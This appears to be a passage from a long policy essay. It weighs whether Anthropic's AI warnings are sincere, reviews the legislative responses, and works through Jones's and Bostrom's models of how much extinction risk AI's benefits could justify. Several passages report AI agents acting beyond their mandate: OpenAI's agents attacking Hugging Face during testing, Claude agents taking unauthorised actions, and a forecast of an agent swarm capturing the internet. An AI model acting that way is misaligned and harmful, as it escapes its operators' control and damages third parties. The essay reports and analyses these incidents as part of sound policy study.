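| Outside checks | Friendly reviewers and favourable findings | Checks that only large companies can afford | Access for critics, and publication of bad results |

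### Lobbying and costs

Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 does not look much like regulatory capture. It supported a law that covered itself and spared most small companies. It also opposed a ban on state laws, even though the ban would have freed it from rules it later had to follow. In November 2026 Amodei wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that had captured the federal rules would want them to override state rules. He also said there that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, which contradicts Sacks's claim that the laboratories want an approval process instead of liability.

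The charge of self-interest is stronger against compulsory testing. If testing each new model cost $20 million, that would be 0.3% of a year's revenue for a company earning $7 billion, as Anthropic did at the 2025 rate, and 20% for one earning $100 million. According to an August article in Fortune (2026), Sacks argues that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wants, and that they would eliminate startups and open-source models. This is exaggerated, because OpenAI and Google could comply too, and an exemption like the one in SB 53 would protect most startups. Developers who publish their models' weights would struggle with rules that require continuing safeguards because they can't withdraw a dangerous model, but that is also a reason for such rules.

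Amodei's position on liability is also convenient for Anthropic in one respect. He wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that wanted to be as accountable as possible would have asked for strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness. The European Union will apply strict product liability to software from 9 December.

Anthropic has accepted real costs, but they are hard to measure. In 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei said meant giving up significant short-term revenue. It withheld Claude Mythos from general customers for nine weeks. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That pause is weaker evidence of unusual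 caution, because OpenAI also paused some work, and any company might do so after such an embarrassment.

The November delay is better evidence, since no incident forced it and no rival had agreed to match it. It was also the kind of unilateral step that Kaplan had said in February would help nobody. Perhaps the company's leaders changed their minds as the danger grew. But delaying is also easier for a company in the lead, because six weeks may not be long enough for a rival to overtake it. A second delay, while a competitor was ahead, would give outsiders much stronger evidence.

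### Timing, the share price and outside checks

Anthropic published its June report days after it reportedly filed confidentially for its share offering, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Fudan University pointed out the timing. The September essay also appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares.

Such coincidences are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic warns so often. It issued at least six prominent warnings between October 2025 and November 2026, counting the one about Mythos. If their timing were random over those 14 months, the chance of at least one coming within a week of any given event would be about 20%, and a share offering involves several such events. The September essay can also obviously be explained by the Hugging Face attack and METR's report on it two weeks before the essay.

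The delay was announced 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to attract buyers in the offering. This counts a little against the marketing explanation. But a company that expected a delay to frighten investors would also have preferred to announce it after the offering.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They fell below that price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats' *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December they were trading at roughly $120, about 45% above it, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The rise doesn't show that the delay increased the share price, though people who think that fear sells can cite it. Some of the rise may have come before 30 November, and other company news, including cryptography results published that day, could also have moved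 the price. Comparing Anthropic's shares with those of other technology companies in the hours after the announcement would give a better estimate of the delay's effect.

Even then, a reward would not prove Anthropic had sought it. Investors may prefer a company that looks less likely to cause a disaster. But the rise does mean the delay has not visibly cost shareholders anything so far, so it can't count as a great sacrifice on their part.

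Anthropic has accepted more outside scrutiny than the marketing explanation would predict. It agreed to let METR review incidents involving its agents, and embedded evaluators had begun work by November. Sacks has questioned METR's independence, but METR published a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic, that the company's August risk report had understated how much its research was accelerating. A company selling itself through fear would have been more likely to overstate the acceleration. But the understatement also counts against the view that Anthropic's concern is sincere, as does its redaction of METR's most informative evidence.

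Marketing is therefore the weakest of the three explanations on its own, although Anthropic has surely enjoyed the attention. Sincere concern explains most of the record, if one allows that the company prefers remedies it finds acceptable. The charge of regulatory capture is still worth pressing against specific proposals. Legislators could ask Anthropic which of its proposed rules it would still support if they restricted the market leader more than everyone else.

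### Why a bad motive doesn't make a warning false

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* says it is fair to have "a modicum of skepticism" about a man with so much money at stake. It is fair, but suspicion is only useful for claims that rest on Amodei's word. The Hugging Face attack doesn't, because OpenAI, a rival with every reason to play it down, admitted that its agents were responsible. Even if Amodei had written about the attack purely to sell shares, that wouldn't change the fact that it happened.

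METR's findings and OpenAI's own figures on research by its agents support Amodei's claim that AI research is speeding up, although much of the detail is confidential. His prediction about a swarm that captures the internet depends most on his own judgment, so his interests and earlier forecasts are relevant.

Sincerity is no guarantee of accuracy either. The biologists of 1974 had little to gain from their alarm, and it still proved false.

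Sacks's point that laboratories are free to slow down would likewise still be correct if he had made it for money. He is a venture capitalist, and lighter regulation might well benefit the companies that people like him invest in.

An investor quoted by Fortune in August complained instead about the consequences of the warnings. He blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which he said had fed opposition to data centres and might endanger American leadership. If the warnings are exaggerated, these are real harms of a false alarm. But people also object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity prices, and nobody has measured how much Amodei's essays added.

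### What the warnings changed in Washington and London

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills to regulate frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

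The SAFE AI Act closely resembles Amodei's September proposals for embedded evaluators and limits on the rate of progress, so he may have influenced it. The resemblance is poor evidence that he did, because legislators could have taken the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, as he did. Bank supervisors already work inside the firms they oversee. OpenAI had also promised similar access, company staff had signed their letter about pacing, and the summer's attacks had given Congress its own reason to act. Amodei's November essay probably came too late to have much effect on bills that were public by 4 December.

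The draft also departs from what Anthropic wants. Under the draft, evaluators would work for the government, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That is apparently a stricter test than the reasonable care that Amodei favours. If Anthropic had written the bill for its own benefit, it would probably have left that out. Drafts, lobbying records or the testimony of congressional staff could show whether the company supplied particular clauses. In the case of SB 53, Anthropic itself has said that it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption.

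Trump's hostile post of 14 September is the American response most clearly connected to the warnings. His later task force is harder to connect to them because it also followed a summer of attacks by AI agents. Amodei wrote that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had since advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The administration may have adopted part of Amodei's plan, or arrived at it through talks with several companies.

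On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

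Burnham shares the fear of self-improving AI that Anthropic described in June and Amodei repeated in September, so the company may have helped put it on the agenda. But he spoke on the day that Amodei announced the training delay, which was too soon for the announcement to have prompted his plan for the G20. A parliamentary committee had already called for a British AI bill in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

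## What delaying AI would cost: the arguments of Jones and Bostrom

Slowing AI down, as Amodei has proposed, would also postpone whatever good it might do. If a cure arrived two years late, some patients would die who could have been saved, but nobody could name them. These deaths are hard to see, like those from Japan's reactor shutdown after Fukushima, but anyone who calls for a delay still has to count the harm it does.

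The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both tried to calculate how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. Their answers range from almost none to 97% or more, depending on the assumptions. Most of the difference comes from how much longer they assume people would live and whose lives they count. The benefits researchers have measured so far are much smaller than those in either calculation.

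### What Andreessen and Amodei promised

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called developing AI a moral obligation. He promised every child an "infinitely patient" tutor, and every scientist, doctor and political leader an AI assistant. He also predicted faster growth in productivity and wages, more new medicines, and fewer deaths in wars because commanders would make better decisions.

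His evidence was mostly about people. He cited research showing that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from school to health, and argued that human intelligence had raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He supported his claims about AI with little more than a few links, including one to a news story about chatbots that seemed more empathetic than doctors. The research on human intelligence doesn't show that people gain the same advantages by using an intelligent machine, and a student who lets one do the homework, for example, may learn less.

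In his notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs complained that it ignored the harm people have done with their intelligence. He also pointed out that Andreessen was inconsistent, describing AI as infinitely compassionate when he promised benefits but as mere code that wants nothing when he dismissed the danger of extinction as a "category error". The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that software doesn't have to be alive to do serious things its owners never asked for. Andreessen also had money at stake, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*).

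Amodei made a more specific case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run experiments through robots or human assistants. He guessed that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He thought this might prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

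Amodei reasoned that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique. A small number of people make these discoveries, many of which could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei thought that with a much larger number of talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He did not expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because cells grow at their own speed and experiments have to follow one another.

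This argument can at least be tested by counting the important new techniques that appear once such an AI exists. The forecast about lifespans is weaker. Amodei called it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing. He acknowledged this and said his list did not rest on any rigorous method.

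Amodei also explained why he usually talks about risks rather than benefits. He wrote that market forces will deliver most of the benefits anyway, that people's choices can greatly change the risks, and that a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. Focusing on risks is sensible for a developer as long as its warnings don't slow the technology down. Once the developer asks for a slowdown, it can no longer take the timing of the benefits for granted, and it owes the public an estimate of what people would lose from the delay.

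### What researchers have measured

Weather forecasting is one of AI's clearest gains so far. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September. The model was more accurate about where storms would go, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and about as accurate about their strength. An extra day could make an evacuation much easier, but these figures measure accuracy, not lives saved, which also depend on whether people leave.

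Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested something close to the tutor that Andreessen had promised, and their results conflict.

| Trial | Who used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | School classes led by teachers, for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a normal year's progress |
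| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, alongside Khan Academy's lessons | Small gains, similar to those from the lessons without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Students of 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course |

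If scores follow a normal distribution, the gain in Sierra Leone would lift an average pupil above about 60% of the others, and the loss at the American university would leave an average student above only about 36%. Averaging the three results would be a mistake because the pupils, tutors and tests were so different. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while the pupils in Tennessee seldom used the tutor, so how a school organises the tutor's use may matter more than how patient the software is. The stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained the most, although the technology is meant to help every child. Google DeepMind was also reporting on its own company's product.

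These results provide little evidence about whether a much more capable AI could cure cancer, but they are a good reason to discount any promise of benefits to people that is based only on what a machine can do.

### Jones's model, step by step

Jones, of Stanford University, noticed that developers such as Altman were promising enormous benefits while warning of disaster. He did some rough calculations out of curiosity and was surprised by the result, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the university's economic policy institute, SIEPR. He developed the calculations into a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

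Suppose that each year of using an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g but also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If society chooses to use the AI for T years, consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive at the end is e^(−δT).

To compare growth with the risk of death, Jones needs to know what a year of life is worth. He takes a typical American estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Call this ratio v. Another year of AI then brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, and it is worth having as long as the gain is larger. People should therefore stop using the AI when

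v = g/δ.

Population size and the rate at which people discount the future both cancel out, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. At the start, v is 6, so the risk from a further year costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% growth the year brings, so the risk is worth taking. But v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. They should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10.

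How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If c is consumption relative to today's, v is 6 + ln c. So v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

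When the curvature γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume, and v is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Reaching that level of consumption takes only 4.5 years and brings a total risk of about 4%. These figures match Jones's own table, which also includes a γ of 3.

| Curvature (γ) | Rise in consumption | Years of AI use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
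| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life is already above that, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature. In the logarithmic case, doubling the risk changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up", and experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of two. The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but governments can't use it to decide whether to go ahead.

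To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The years in T therefore measure how intensively people use the AI, not calendar time.

### How longer lives change the result

In a second version, Jones considers a single decision whether to adopt AI, with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth taking in each case.

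| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For the two higher curvatures, even infinite wealth hardly justifies more risk than 10% growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones effectively discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth a third more. Three-quarters of that larger amount equals the original, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk of losing everything, and growth adds only a few percentage points to that.

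The case for taking a large risk thus depends almost entirely on medical gains. Jones assumed those gains to see what would follow, rather than estimating them. Amodei made the best-known argument that AI could double lifespans, and he called it a guess. Jones also compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so he credits AI with any treatment that doctors would eventually have found without it.

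Another limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the model counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and on their view the acceptable risks would be lower.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom became well known for warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that waiting too long for it could also be a deadly mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds such an AI, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people already die every day.

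Writers on extinction risk often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation, but will die fairly soon without it and may live for many healthy years if it succeeds. A sensible patient might accept a considerable risk, and might also wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long.

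The paper considers only people who are alive now and gives no weight to those who might be born later. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. After a successful launch of superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives people a longer life on average than never launching when

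(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97% limit depends on valuing the 1,400th year as much as the next one. If people discount the future by 3% a year, as they do in some of Bostrom's later calculations, the limit falls to about 44%. Bostrom recognises that the choice between now and never is artificial, and most of his paper is about when to launch.

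### When waiting is better

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom calculates the best delay from the starting risk and the rate at which safety work reduces it. For example, a reduction of 10% a year would lower a 20% risk to 18% after one year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any discounting.

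| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

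Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves very fast. The formula in the paper's appendix reproduces all these values. One entry in the full table appears to be an error. The table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and a reduction of 1% a year, but the formula gives about 31.

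A more serious problem is that Bostrom assumes 2.5% of people die every year, starting immediately, to get an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people alive. Most of today's population is young and will die decades from now. The assumption therefore makes the next few years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they would be. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best delay, for a starting risk of 20% and a reduction of 10% a year, from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because today's population would age during the delay.

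Bostrom also expects safety work to go much faster once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. If the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to wait nine months after AGI becomes available. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years.

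Amodei's claim that current models are a "gold mine" for safety research gives this idea some support. But Bostrom assumes in his calculation that an AGI is harmless until someone launches it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A company that rushed to build AGI to study it would have to be sure it could contain it.

In another version of the model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is and runs safety tests. It launches early if the tests go well and waits if they go badly. Testing raised the expected benefit in all eight scenarios, but by at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumed the tests were infrequent and rather insensitive. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results affect the launch.

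### People who don't exist yet

The most common complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it ignores future generations. On LessWrong, the internet forum where Bostrom posted the paper, one reader compared this to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do so. Bostrom replied in the discussion that he did not consider the paper's perspective correct or complete, but thought it worth working out as one part of a larger moral view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations.

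That is a fair defence of studying the question, but the answer depends heavily on whether future people are counted. A year's delay would lose about 62 million lives if superintelligence would otherwise have saved them all. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. If extinction would also prevent another 99 generations of the same size, a reduction of 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000, is enough.

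*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) models when to launch AGI from humanity's point of view. Waiting makes sense as long as the chance of a safe launch is improving faster than the risk that another danger, such as nuclear war, ends humanity first is accumulating. If those other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. Bostrom's table gives eight months for the same case. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

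Giving more weight to future generations doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's model, it reduces the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. The 90% figure again comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If the future is very long, getting longer lives a few decades later would lose only a tiny part of it, and accepting a 90% risk would be absurd if waiting could reduce it.

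### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but extinction would also kill the people who had rejected the gamble. People would also have good reasons to disagree about whether to take it. With a curvature of 2, an average American in Jones's model values a year of life at 6 years of their own consumption and would refuse a yearly risk of 2%. Someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would accept that risk.

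Bostrom draws a similar conclusion about the old and the sick, who have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the people who are worst off, he argues, it should launch superintelligence sooner. This is a serious challenge to comfortable people who call for long delays, but it assumes that the poor and the sick would get the treatments. One reader on LessWrong feared that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Bostrom's calculations leave out that possibility, since they include only a long, good life or a quick death.

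People may also want things that have little to do with how long they themselves live. The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out much of what people care about, such as their children's survival. Bostrom does discuss concern for children, but thinks concern for ageing parents roughly balances it. Another reader noted that many people, religious or not, find biological immortality repellent.

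No calculation can settle whether a few companies may make this decision for everyone. But surgeons have to tell patients the risks and the alternatives even when they are sure that an operation is a good idea, and the surgical comparison suggests that developers who believe in building superintelligence should tell the public at least as much.

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarized it under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

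### Benefits that don't need a frontier model

If developers paused training of the most capable models, people would still have the existing ones. Schools could keep learning how to use AI tutors, and forecasters could keep using their specialised hurricane model. The loss from a delay is only the difference between what people could do with the next frontier models and what they could do with existing and specialised AI.

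That difference might be large for medicine. Amodei's forecast depends on an AI that directs the whole research process, rather than one that only analyses data. But specialised systems have already made important contributions, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize.

If medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting for it. In Bostrom's example, the rate of age-related decline drops by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe AI, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Several readers thought he should have estimated how likely such a breakthrough was. Their criticism was fair, since he examines several rates of safety progress in detail but never compares superintelligence with spending the same money and talent on ageing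 research. He replied that progress on ageing had been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, that is another reason to delay superintelligence, the last and most dangerous step.

### What a delay would have to achieve

Jones's main results leave out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer, although he mentions it at the end of his paper. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses, and the corrected code favoured a pause in some cases where the original had not. Such calculations are evidently easy to get wrong even when everyone agrees on the assumptions.

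The most important of those assumptions is how fast safety work reduces the risk, and nobody has measured it. In Bostrom's table, a starting risk of 20% justifies no delay if the risk falls by 1% a year, and a delay of 2.6 years if it falls by 50% a year. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about a pause only because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds.

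A badly designed pause could also make matters worse. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, including secret military projects, research moving to less careful countries, and a temporary ban becoming permanent. A pause might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. He considers a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up.

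Anthropic's six-week training delay is close to that kind of pause. If it postponed superintelligence by the full six weeks, about 7 million people would die in that time. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by almost 0.09 percentage points to offset those deaths. The number of deaths caused by the delay is probably much lower, since other companies are still training their models and superintelligence may not save everyone. Anthropic could help people judge whether the delay was worthwhile by publishing what its researchers learned during those weeks and how much safer they think the new model has become.
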